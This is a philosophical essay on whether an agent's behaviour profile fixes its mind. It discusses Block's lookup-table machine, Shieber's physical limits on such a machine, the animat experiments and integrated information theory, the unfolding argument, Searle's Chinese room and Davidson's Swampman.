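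Charity about beliefs also depends on the surroundings. Suppose two identical robots always press T, and neither can sense the difference between tea and coffee. One has always worked at a machine where T gives tea, and the other at a machine with the wires crossed, where T gives coffee. Their behaviour profiles are the same. To make their beliefs true, a charitable interpreter has to say that the first robot expects and wants tea, and that the second expects and wants coffee. The interpreter is using the principle that was supposed to choose between opposite goals for Ana, but has assigned different goals to two agents with the same profile because their inputs came from different machines. Such a pair would be harder to find among people, because people can taste what they drink.

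## A machine that answers from a table

The two robots at the drinks machines differed only in their surroundings. Another test keeps the behaviour profile constant and changes the inner workings. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can keep up its side of any conversation by looking up each reply in a table. If the machine has no thoughts, a behaviour profile doesn't fix whether an agent has beliefs, goals or a self-model, let alone what they are about.

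### How the machine works

Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the character consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that start with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them. In a simpler version, the programmers choose a single reply for each situation and arrange the conversations as a branching tree. Philosophers often call the machine Blockhead.

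The machine has to look up the whole conversation so far, because the right reply to a remark depends on what came before it. Suppose a man says that his name is Pradeep and asks ten minutes later, "What's my name?" If the machine looked up only the latest remark, it would give the same answer to everyone who asked this. Pelczar similarly points out that a version that uses spreadsheets could never learn anything if it had only one sheet.

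McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that the tree version can leave the machine's own replies out of the index, because the other party's remarks already determine them. But it must store timings, because a machine that answered every question instantly would be easy to detect. Aunt Bertha, for example, would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

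Such a table lists a complete behaviour profile up to a time limit, and the machine contains little else. So if the behaviour profile fixes the mind, this machine should have a mind.

The table would be enormous even for a short exchange. Suppose the other party types 1,000 keystrokes, using only the 26 letters and the space bar. The number of possible strings is

27¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴³¹

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and 1,000 keystrokes is fewer than 200 words. Most of the strings are gibberish, but the machine needs a reply to gibberish too, since a person would have one. Block's estimate for an hour-long conversation counts only meaningful sentences. If there are 10¹⁵ of these and an hour has room for 100, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. McDermott allows longer remarks and gets about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ places in the tree.

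### Block's argument

Block's target is the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people. His argument has four steps:

1. If the capacity to reply sensibly is enough for intelligence, everything that has the capacity is intelligent.
2. The table machine has the capacity, for conversations of any length the programmers choose.
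3. The table machine is not intelligent.
4. So the capacity is not enough, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

Block argues that three well-known earlier objections to behaviourism don't defeat this view. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that behaviour depends on many mental states at once. Someone who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if she recognises it and doesn't mind owing a favour in return, so we can't define her desire by her behaviour alone. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and others who fake it perfectly. The third objection was that paralysed people have minds but can't act.

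These cases work well against behaviourist accounts of pain or desire. But a person who is paralysed or pretends to be stupid still has the *capacity* to reply sensibly. And although someone could fake pain, it is hard to see how anything unintelligent could fake intelligence in every possible conversation. Block's machine is meant to do this.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit it shows belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

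In a footnote, Block says that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing would be just as simple. So he doesn't think intelligence depends on the causal past, though these comparisons might suggest that the problem is where the replies came from. He also denies that a mind must work like ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to say that Martians who talked and traded with us didn't think, just because their psychology worked differently. He claims only that at least one way of producing the behaviour does not count as thinking.

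The machine is a counterexample to the claim that the profile fixes the mind only if it has the same profile as someone who thinks. Block admits that a machine that only gives sensible replies doesn't duplicate any real person, but the programmers could use a complete theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. The machine also falls silent after an hour, and she does not. Block answers that people also stop eventually, and that nobody could pass a test lasting 500 years. The programmers could make the table last as long as she will. He also imagines programmers who keep lengthening the table forever without seeing the questions.

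### What behaviour does fix

The behaviour profile does reveal something about a machine's insides, as a push-button lamp can show. Once a second, the lamp registers either a press or no press. A press turns the light on if it was off, and off if it was on. Two inner states are enough for this:

| Presses so far | Input | Light | Presses afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | no press | off | even |
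| even | press | on | odd |
| odd | no press | on | odd |
| odd | press | off | even |

The mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode published the general principle in 1957 and 1958, for machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. Applied to the lamp, two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation would lead to the same outputs from then on. A machine must be in different states after histories that are not equivalent, or it couldn't respond differently later, but it can be in the same state after equivalent ones. The smallest possible machine therefore has one state for each group of equivalent histories, and it is unique except for the names of its states.

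Edward Moore had shown in 1956 how to shrink a larger machine to this size. For example, a lamp that counts presses in fours has states 0, 1, 2 and 3. Moore's method first groups the states that respond alike to any single input, which puts 0 with 2, and 1 with 3. It then splits any group whose members move to different groups after the same input. A press moves both members of each group to the other group, so neither group splits and two states remain.

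A third lamp could work like Block's machine and look up the entire sequence of presses in a table. To run for ten seconds, it would need a table entry for every possible history of up to nine seconds, or 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 entries. For those ten seconds, nobody could tell the three lamps apart from the outside.

The profile thus fixes which differences in its past a machine must keep track of. Anything that talks as Aunt Bertha does must be in one state after hearing that a man's name is Pradeep and in another after hearing that it is Fred. But a machine can keep track of more than it needs to. The lamp that counts in fours distinguishes two presses from none, although its behavior will never show this. Someone who thinks the profile fixes the mind has to say that such hidden differences are never mental, and so that a record of the past that could never affect what a person said or did would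 not be a memory.

The profile also leaves open how a machine stores the information it tracks. Numbering all 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ places in McDermott's tree takes fewer than 60,000 bits, or about 7 kilobytes. McDermott points out that these bits could describe Aunt Bertha's beliefs, such as that she has a husband called Herb, rather than being an arbitrary serial number. The machine would update this description as the conversation goes on. A diagram of the tree would look the same either way. So a machine whose states form a huge tree doesn't necessarily work by mindless lookup, because any ordinary computer that runs for an hour without repeating a state fits such a diagram too.

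### Could such a machine exist?

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that it could not pass even a short test in the real universe. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each additional character roughly doubles the number of conversations the machine must store. Shieber puts the capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, even if each smallest volume that physics allows could hold one bit. A machine that filled the universe would run out of replies after about 670 characters, which take less than a minute to say.

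His calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) refine this estimate:

| Memorising machine | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| As big as the universe | 37 seconds |
| The same storage density, allowing time for signals to cross the machine | 27 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | under 6 seconds |

The limit hardly depends on the assumptions. If the universe were ten times as wide, the first machine would gain only 0.6 seconds.

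A machine might still get lucky with the questions it receives, so Shieber calculates a limit on how likely this is. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it replies sensibly in at least three-quarters of *k* conversations chosen at random is less than e^(−*k*/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Good performance in a large enough sample is therefore very strong evidence of a general capacity, and no machine that fits in the universe could get this capacity from memorised replies alone.

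This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that a fluent speaker might be a lookup table. It also protects the weaker claim that, given the laws of nature, agents with the same profile have the same mind. But Block's argument targets the stronger claim that thinking *consists in* having the right profile, and that claim has to hold in every possible case. Block also suggested that the machine might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that, under current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides.

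Block also describes machines that don't need a table. One holds a description of every neuron in your brain and calculates what you would do next. In another, a tiny person who speaks only Chinese works out your replies in English from a manual about your psychology, much like John Searle's Chinese room. These machines need far less storage, and some may be physically possible. But Block says only that they are *arguably* unintelligent, and according to Shieber he later said that this part of the paper goes too far. The verdict that a machine has no thoughts is thus much less convincing for a machine whose parts track the workings of a real brain than for the table machine, which could not exist.

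### Does it really behave like a person?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine is not intelligent but disagrees with Block about why. He argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. He agrees with Wittgenstein that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

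The behaviour of a machine that only types has obvious faults. When people say that it is raining, they also look out of the window and pick up an umbrella. The machine does neither, and if someone asks about this morning's news, it can only give a reply that somebody wrote earlier. Block answers the point about news by saying that an intelligent person could also be out of touch, like Robinson Crusoe.

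He answers the more general worry by extending the machine to a robot. Suppose a Martian's eyes work like a film camera and send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such pictures, and so only finitely many sequences of them in a given time. The same could be true of its other senses. Programmers could then in principle list every possible sequence of sensations and write down a suitable movement for the robot to make in response to each, such as picking up an umbrella when it rains.

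If the robot's behaviour profile matches a person's completely, a defender of behaviourism can distinguish the two only by using a broader notion of behaviour. They could say, for example, that the robot never really *answers* a question, because someone chose its reply before anyone asked. But that is a fact about the robot's causal past or inner workings, so two agents could have the same profile even though only one of them answered questions. This defence would therefore not support the claim that the profile fixes the mind.

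### Can a table have a mind?

McDermott thinks the machine might be intelligent. He starts with an ordinary program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and assumes, for the sake of argument, that such a program could have beliefs. The program runs in a loop, reading a remark, updating its beliefs and replying. Programmers sometimes make a loop faster by writing out its repetitions one after another. Because the conversation lasts only an hour and the number of possible remarks is finite, a programmer could write out every repetition for every possible remark. Further routine changes would turn the result into Block's table. None of these changes affects what the program does, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it would stop thinking.

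A series of small changes can still end somewhere very different from where it began, as when a man loses his hair one strand at a time. The procedure must also fill in the replies by working out what the Aunt Bertha program would say in every possible conversation, which looks very much like running the program every time. If running it produces thoughts, they may have occurred while the table was being built, and the table may only record their results. McDermott rules out tables made by actors performing every conversation, on the grounds that these merely transmit the actors' thoughts. It isn't clear why a table made by running a thinking program should be different.

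Pelczar goes further and says Block's machine definitely has a mind. In his version, surgeons replace your brain with a computer that runs a workbook of spreadsheets. The first column of each sheet lists possible states of your senses, the second gives the signals to send to your muscles, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. Your body goes on moving and talking exactly as it would have. Pelczar's input-output functionalism implies you would keep all your beliefs and desires. Most functionalists think you would lose them, because they think the processing between input and output matters.

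His causal argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Our cognitive features are the ones primarily responsible for the behaviour, and the dispositions to behave, that we normally take as evidence of a mind.
2. The features primarily responsible for these are input-output features of our brains.
3. So our cognitive features are input-output features of our brains.

He uses "primarily responsible" to mean that the features are typically the immediate causes of the behaviour and directly sustain the dispositions. He treats the first premise as common sense, because we ordinarily think that beliefs cause people to act. He expects opponents to reject it and say that beliefs are part of the deeper wiring, which supports the input-output features.

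The second premise is also open to doubt, though Pelczar calls it uncontroversial. The immediate cause of picking up an umbrella is the firing of motor neurons, which nobody would call a belief about rain. The other input-output features are dispositions, and philosophers disagree about whether dispositions cause anything. Block mentions Gilbert Ryle's view that a glass's brittleness is just the fact that it breaks easily, and does not cause it to break. If Ryle was right, the cause of the behaviour is whatever in the brain underlies the disposition, which would include the wiring.

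Pelczar's evolutionary argument is longer:

1. The primary evolved properties of our brains are cognitive.
2. The primary evolved properties of our brains are those by which they give our bodies advantageous dispositions to behave.
3. So our cognitive properties are those by which our brains give our bodies such dispositions.
4. The properties that do this are our brains' input-output properties.
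5. So our cognitive properties are input-output properties.

The second premise needs a small repair because brains also control breathing and body temperature, so Pelczar excludes such automatic functions from the first two premises. The fourth premise seems safer than the second premise of the causal argument. Wiring affects what a body does only by affecting how the brain's outputs depend on its inputs, so a brain with different wiring whose outputs depended on its inputs in the same way would give the body the same dispositions.

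Pelczar acknowledges that opponents are most likely to reject the first premise. Evolution may have favoured brains for the behaviour they produced, while thinking was *how* they produced it. Polar bears' fur evolved because it keeps them warm, but it does so partly by being thick, and a thin modern fabric could keep a bear just as warm. Pelczar needs thinking to be like the warmth, which anything with the right effects would provide, whereas Block needs it to be more like the thickness, which is a feature of one way of producing those effects. Facts about natural selection don't seem to settle this, since both sides agree about which behaviour evolution favoured.

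Pelczar uses evolution only as evidence of what thinking is. In his view, a brain that came together by chance would have the same thoughts as yours if it had the same input-output properties, so an agent does not need an evolutionary past to think.

Pelczar argues that his opponents must show that some inner feature is necessary for thought. One suggestion is efficiency. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avoid an explosion of search, and Block's machine does not do this. Pelczar replies that a wasteful brain can still think, just as a wasteful light bulb still gives light. Block also rejects the suggestion, on the grounds that a behaviourist who requires efficiency has conceded that the inner processing matters.

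Pelczar also considers a much smaller change to the brain. Suppose that one part of it is in one state whenever you believe the shop is open, and in another whenever you believe it is closed. A surgeon switches this part from "open" to "closed" and at the same time rewires its connections, so that the switch affects nothing else. You would say and do exactly what you would have without the surgery. Pelczar thinks you would still believe the shop is open. That seems right, but most functionalists can agree with him. They identify a belief by its causes and effects, and after the rewiring, the part's new state has the causes and effects that the old one had. The case counts against the view that a belief is a particular state of a particular bit of tissue, but it doesn't help settle the dispute about Block's machine.

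### How earlier states cause later ones

The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object more specifically, in a textbook on the mind, that the state behind the early replies of Block's machine plays the wrong kind of role in causing the state behind its later ones. The state that makes a sundial or a carburettor work on Monday is a major cause of the state that makes it work on Tuesday. People are more complicated, because what they do on Tuesday also depends on what has happened to them and what they have thought since Monday, but their earlier thoughts still help to produce their later ones. In Block's machine, nearly everything is written down in advance, and all that changes is which part of the table is active.

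Pelczar answers that the machine's earlier states do affect later ones, because the sheet open now depends on which sheets were open before and on the sensory input since then. The only real difference he finds is that someone wrote down all the machine's possible states in advance. Suppose that, before you were born, a demon who could predict everything wrote down every way your brain might respond at any moment. This would not stop you from thinking. Now suppose that your brain can't get from one state to the next by itself, and the demon uses his notebook to move it along at every moment. Many early modern philosophers believed that God does something like this for everything in the world. Pelczar thinks it would be absurd to say that nobody has ever had a belief if those philosophers were right.

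The demon case shows that thought can survive an odd kind of causation between one moment and the next. But the demon leaves you with an ordinary brain at each moment, and a critic can say that you still think because you have that brain, whose organisation the spreadsheets lack.

Comparing the lamps gives a better version of the objection. In the two-state lamp, one part records whether the number of presses is odd or even, so if that part flips by accident, every later response will be wrong. In the lamp with 1,023 places, an error in one entry spoils the response to only one history. People seem more like the two-state lamp. If Aunt Bertha came to believe that her husband was called Harold, that one belief would cause her to get his name wrong in countless conversations. The table has no such common cause of its replies, so someone would have to change a vast number of separate entries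 to produce the same mistakes.

This difference doesn't appear in the behaviour profile, because an accidental change to a machine's parts isn't one of its inputs. The difference counts against Pelczar only if a belief has to be a state that explains many different responses. He needs the pattern of responses to be enough for belief, whatever explains it. His answer to a related objection about reasoning relies on the same premise. He says that to infer from the cock's crowing that the sun is about to rise, one belief must depend on another. He thinks the beliefs in Block's machine meet this condition because its input-output states depend on one another just as a person's do.

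The objection also applies only to a literal table. A machine that recorded its place in the tree as a description of Aunt Bertha's beliefs could store her husband's name once and use it in every reply.

Block's case may be stronger for self-models than for beliefs in general. An agent that uses a self-model would draw on it for many different responses. The literal table might contain everything Aunt Bertha would say about her bad knee, but no single part of it both represents the knee and shapes all those replies. It resembles the robot that stored its raw record without compressing it into a model that included the robot.

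An input-output functionalist could reply that having a self-model requires only a consistent pattern of self-description. The machine would then have a self-model, but a badly mistaken one. McDermott imagines that the machine, if asked whether it was a program, would say that its husband would get a chuckle out of the idea. On this view, it would take itself to be a married woman sitting at a keyboard.

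## Two simulated creatures with the same score and different wiring

Nobody could build Block's table, but much simpler systems can also do equally well at a task while working differently inside. In an evolution experiment at the University of Wisconsin, simulated creatures with two kinds of wiring evolved to play the same game perfectly. Larissa Albantakis, one of the researchers, argues that only the creatures with one kind of wiring could have goals of their own. She relies on integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the system does.

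### Thirteen perfect scorers

In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) put simulated creatures called *animats* at the bottom of a world 16 squares wide and 36 high. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and a block that leaves one side comes back on the other. Each animat is three squares wide and can move one square sideways at each step. It has to catch blocks one square wide and avoid blocks three squares wide.

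The animat's brain has at most eight parts: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. Each part is either on or off. A sensor is on when a block is directly above it. The sensors sit at the two ends of the animat, so only a wide block can turn both on at once. A single reading can't show which way a block is drifting, so the animat needs some memory.

The brains started with no connections. In each generation, 100 animats faced 128 blocks each, and higher scorers were more likely to leave mutated copies in the next generation. The researchers ran 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced perfect scorers. In six of the 13, the hidden elements affect each other, so signals can travel in a loop. In the other seven, signals only move forward from sensors to motors, except that hidden elements can affect their own next state, which gives them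 a memory.

Animats with the same perfect score can behave differently. Across all generations, the researchers counted 332 patterns of behaviour among perfect scorers with loops between their elements and 44 among those without. An animat's movements also affect what its sensors detect next, so animats that move differently receive different inputs. Two perfect scorers can therefore differ in both recorded history and behaviour profile, and the experiment doesn't test whether either of these fixes the mind. But all the animats evolved under the same selection rule, so someone who thinks that selection gives states their content could say that animats with loops and animats without them both have the goal of catching small blocks.

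### What integrated information measures

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, agrees that "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes both kinds of animat perfectly. She thinks this description takes an observer's point of view of the game, and uses integrated information to ask whether a goal could matter to the animat itself.

Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004. It measures how much a system's present state constrains its own previous and next states, and how much of that constraint would be lost by dividing the system. In the version Albantakis uses, a division blocks one part's influence on another but leaves any influence in the opposite direction. Integrated information, written Φ, is roughly the smallest loss that any division causes.

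Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, give an example with two elements, a light detector and an output element that it turns on. The output element has no effect on the detector, so blocking influence in that direction does no damage. Φ depends on the least damaging division, so it is zero even though blocking the detector's influence on the output would do damage.

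Suppose the second element feeds back to the detector and makes it more sensitive to light at the next step. Blocking either influence would now disrupt the device, and Φ is 1. The theory implies that this device is conscious, though only minimally. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrated information theory* that it is not a serious problem for the theory to attribute some form of consciousness to very simple things, though many people would take this as a reason to reject it.

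The second device still has no state that means "light". A temperature detector wired in the same way would have the same internal causes and effects, so Oizumi and colleagues conclude that it would have the same experience. A similar difficulty arose with the thermostat mechanism, which works equally well in a room or on a water tank. Integrated information might help determine whether there is a subject, but in such a simple system it can't determine what in the outside world the subject's states are about.

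### Why only one brain might be an entity

Albantakis's argument has four main steps:

1. A goal can matter to a system itself only if it is present in the way the system's parts affect one another.
2. The system must also be a single entity whose boundary doesn't depend on where an observer draws it.
3. A set of elements is such an entity only if every part of it affects, and is affected by, the rest. The boundary goes around the set with the highest Φ.
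4. The brains with loops contain such a set, and the brains without them don't.

The first step explains why Albantakis wants more than a correlation between a hidden element's state and, say, the size of a block. A researcher has to choose which features of the world to look for, and the animat may make no use of the correlation. The third step offers a way to decide where an agent ends, which Abel and colleagues think depends on an observer's choices. In the animat with loops, the boundary goes around two hidden elements. It leaves out the sensors, which nothing in the brain affects, and the motors, which affect nothing in the brain. Albantakis calls the other animat's brain "a cascade of switches".

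The second and third steps are the most doubtful. The brain without loops remembers where a block has been and uses this to move to the right place. If that isn't enough for a goal because the brain is only a set of switches, it is unclear why letting two of the switches affect each other should help. Albantakis claims only that integration is *necessary* for an agent to have goals of its own, which the experiment illustrates but doesn't test. She says that the two switches could at best specify that "something is probably this way, not that way", and that animats are a long way from having such goals.

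One could also measure an agent's independence without requiring a loop. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) traced the causes of animats' movements back through their brains. In animats that evolved with one sensor instead of two, hidden elements made up a larger share of the immediate causes of movement. This kind of independence comes in degrees, and an animat could have some of it even if none of its elements formed an integrated whole.

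The theory has also changed since the experiment. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) allow a single element to be an entity, so a hidden element that affects its own next state might count as a tiny entity, even in a brain with no other loops. They also say that intentionality, a sense of self and will are not essential to experience, since people can lose each of them in dreams, in meditation or on drugs. So even if the theory is right about which systems are conscious, a conscious system need not have goals or a self-model.

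### Pairs that really do behave alike

A fair test of the behaviour profile needs two systems that respond identically to every possible input. The 2022 paper describes three small circuits that count coins at a tollbooth and open the gate after the eighth. Each has three elements that are either on or off, and all three circuits give the same output after every sequence of coins. Yet Φ is 21.01 for one circuit and 3.64 for another, and the third splits into two smaller entities.

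These circuits are more alike than the lamps that stored different amounts of information about the same button presses. A machine needs at least eight states to count eight coins, and three on-off elements have exactly eight. All three circuits are therefore the smallest machine for the job, and they go through its states in the same order. They differ in which on-off pattern stands for each count, and so in how the elements affect one another.

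Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, think such a difference shouldn't matter. They show that some systems with positive Φ have a twin with the same number of states but a Φ of zero, and that the twins differ only in how their states are labeled. They argue that any measure of consciousness should give both the same value. A defender of the theory can reply that "on" and "off" are conditions of physical parts as well as labels. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description they rely on, and puts integrated information theory below the level of the algorithm. On that reading, consciousness depends on some physical detail that a description of the algorithm leaves out.

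A more general method can remove loops from a network for a fixed period. The push-button lamp, for example, normally uses its present state to determine its next one. To run for ten seconds without this loop, it could have ten copies of the same part, each handling one second and then passing its state to the next copy. No signal returns to a part it has left. Oizumi and colleagues did this for a network with a Φ of 0.76 and produced one with a Φ of zero that gives the same outputs for at least four steps.

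*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that every network with loops has a twin without loops that gives the same outputs with the same probabilities after any chosen delay. In the paper's example, a network of four unreliable elements has 0.28 bits of integrated information and its twin has none. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay could never distinguish them, but also recording one inner element would give odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

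Block's table grows exponentially with the length of a conversation, but an unrolled network grows only in proportion to the time it has to run. If a human brain were a network that updated a thousand times a second, unrolling an hour of its activity would take 3.6 million copies of it. Nobody could connect them all, but there are far more brains than that on Earth. The unrolled brain is therefore harder to dismiss as physically impossible than the table is.

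Wiring does affect behaviour when parts are scarce. In a harder version of the animats' game, with at most four hidden elements, the best brain without loops between elements scored 89.8%, and all eight lineages that scored above 90% had loops. Complicated behaviour in a small animal might therefore be evidence of an integrated brain, but this result doesn't show that behaviour determines whether a brain is integrated.

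### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use such pairs against integrated information theory and any other theory that identifies consciousness with a particular pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts. Their argument has four premises:

1. Scientific tests of consciousness rely on people's reports, or on measurements that go reliably with reports.
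2. For every network with loops, there is one without loops that has the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such networks unless it measures their inner workings.
4. We can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what we are trying to discover.

A theory that makes loops necessary for consciousness is false if it also implies that the unrolled network is conscious. If it implies that the network is not conscious, no experiment could support it.

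Suppose surgeons replace the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with an implant that has no loops but sends exactly the same signals to the rest of her brain. She still says she enjoys the sound of rain. A theory that requires loops seems to imply that she no longer hears it, though neither she nor anyone testing her hearing could find any change.

Doerig and colleagues also apply the argument to what an experience is about. They describe a network that reports seeing a cat. An engineer could add a part with loops whose structure, according to the theory, is the experience of smelling ham, along with other parts that cancel its effect on the output. The network would still report seeing a cat, but the theory would imply that it was smelling ham. If thoughts get their content from experience, the network's reports would be unrelated to its thoughts.

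Critics of the unfolding argument say that it proves too much. *When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) points out that Block's table has the same inputs and outputs as a person but works by a different procedure. By the reasoning of the unfolding argument, no experiment could support a theory on which the procedure matters. But most functionalists hold such a theory, and Doerig and colleagues did not intend to rule out functionalism. The objection seems good, because if only inputs and outputs can count as evidence, the argument favours behaviourism over every theory about internal processes.

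The fourth premise is also open to doubt. Cases where people agree about who is conscious could support a theory, which we could then apply to other cases. According to Barrett and colleagues, a magnetic pulse produces a varied response across wide areas of the brain in conscious people, and a more local and uniform one in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Integrated information theory inspired these experiments, and doctors now measure this response to assess patients with brain injuries. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, describe a patient who can't move or speak but responds to commands by activating the right areas of her brain. They think it fair to conclude that she is conscious.

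Such evidence is much weaker for unrolled networks than for people. Doerig and colleagues can argue that human brains have loops because loops save space, and that loops and consciousness go together in humans for this reason. Barrett and colleagues note that the findings also fit rival theories, and that nobody has yet computed Φ for a real physical system. They distinguish a weak version of the theory, in which researchers look for features that go with consciousness in particular experiments, from a strong version, which identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities everywhere. Only the strong version has clear implications for an unrolled brain.

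Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that the theory undermines itself. If reports can be completely independent of experience, we can't trust reports of experience, but the theory takes its starting points from those reports. A defender might answer that reports can be reliable in ordinary people even if an engineer could build a machine whose reports were all wrong. A fuel gauge can be reliable even though someone could build one that always reads "full".

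Even if the unfolding argument succeeds, it only limits what experiments can show and doesn't prove that the two networks have the same mind. A recording from inside the networks can reveal the physical difference between them. The dispute is about whether that difference is also a mental one.

### The Chinese room

John Searle argued in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, that a system can behave as if it understands without understanding anything. He imagines that he is locked in a room with rules, written in English, for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. He knows no Chinese and never learns what the symbols mean. But he does everything a computer running the same program would do, so running the program can't be enough for understanding.

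The argument applies to any program, even one that follows the steps of human reasoning. It therefore challenges functionalists who reject Block's table for working in the wrong way, as well as people who think the behaviour profile is enough.

The best-known objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the stored symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand. His critics reply that one brain might support two sets of beliefs. The man could answer questions about his own life in English while the memorised program gave quite different answers in Chinese. This reply shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from the man's ignorance alone. But it doesn't show that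 the program understands, and people who find that idea absurd probably still will.

Searle thinks intentionality comes from the causal powers of the brain, much as digestion comes from those of the stomach. A computer simulation of digestion won't digest a pizza. He allows that something other than a brain could think if it had equivalent powers. An obvious reply is that some simulations do produce the real thing. A simulated pocket calculator really adds, and thinking may be more like adding than digesting.

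Searle also doesn't say which of the brain's powers matter. Integrated information theory can be seen as a precise proposal about which ones matter for consciousness. Tononi and Koch say that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain, because its circuits affect one another differently from a brain's. This would support Searle's conclusion about understanding only if understanding depends on consciousness.

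### Intentionality that comes from experience

Several philosophers hold that intentionality does depend on consciousness. Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended this view in 2002. Suppose you seem to see a picture hanging crooked on a wall. Anyone whose experience was exactly like yours, even a brain in a vat that got all its signals from a computer, would also seem to see a crooked picture. Their experience would be accurate if there were such a picture in front of them and inaccurate if there weren't. So what the experience is like seems to determine what would make it accurate, and this gives the experience content, whatever caused it.

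Angela Mendelovici's *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018) adds an argument from colour. Theories that explain content by what a state detects tend to imply that the experience of a blue cup represents a complicated way its surface reflects light. But the experience seems to present the cup as simply blue. Mendelovici argues that we can explain this better if the content comes from the experience itself. Opponents can answer that a state may represent a complicated property without revealing how complicated it is, just as people could think about water before anyone knew its chemistry.

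Unconscious beliefs are probably the most serious difficulty. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, though nothing in her experience at the time has that content. Uriah Kriegel, in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), replies that such states have content only derivatively, because an ideal interpreter would attribute it to them. Mendelovici also treats their content as derivative, but traces it to how people ascribe beliefs to themselves. Kriegel's answer brings back interpretivism for much of mental life, and with it the problem that opposite interpretations can fit the same behaviour. But it gives the interpreter more evidence, since the facts about conscious experience are fixed before any interpretation.

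Kripke's argument about addition raises a further problem for Horgan and Tienson. He denied that any feeling could settle whether someone meant addition or quaddition. They could reply that the experience of understanding a sum is much richer than a feeling such as a headache, but they would still have to explain how it determines the right answers to sums nobody has considered. Their view is more convincing for seeing a crooked picture than for thinking about arithmetic.

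Even if all content comes from experience, the behaviour profile might still fix it. Pelczar thinks that consciousness, like belief, depends only on how outputs depend on inputs. If he is right, two agents with the same profile have the same experiences, and so the same content. To get a counterexample, someone who bases intentionality on experience also needs a reason to think that experience can differ when behaviour doesn't. Integrated information theory implies that it can, but the evidence for the theory in people doesn't yet show that it is right about their unrolled twins.

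## A duplicate person with no past

Unrolling a network changes its internal workings but not its behaviour. In 1987, Donald Davidson described a case in which the internal workings are also the same and only the past is missing. Davidson is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree beside him. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, greets them in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him apart from Davidson.

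Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts, at least to begin with. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends because he has never met them, and he doesn't mean *house* by "house" because he never learned the word. Davidson thought our simplest words and thoughts get their content from whatever regularly caused us to have them. If seeing the moon, and nothing else, leads someone to accept a sentence, the sentence probably means that the moon is there. Nothing has yet led Swampman to accept any sentence. Davidson compared this to sunburn. Two people's skin can be in exactly the same condition, but if the sun burned only one of them, only that person has sunburn.

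Davidson had 70 years of inputs and outputs and his replica, Swampman, starts with none, so their recorded histories differ. But when Swampman forms, he has the same behaviour profile and inner workings that Davidson had just before the lightning. If Swampman has no thoughts, then neither an agent's behaviour profile nor its inner workings fix what it thinks.

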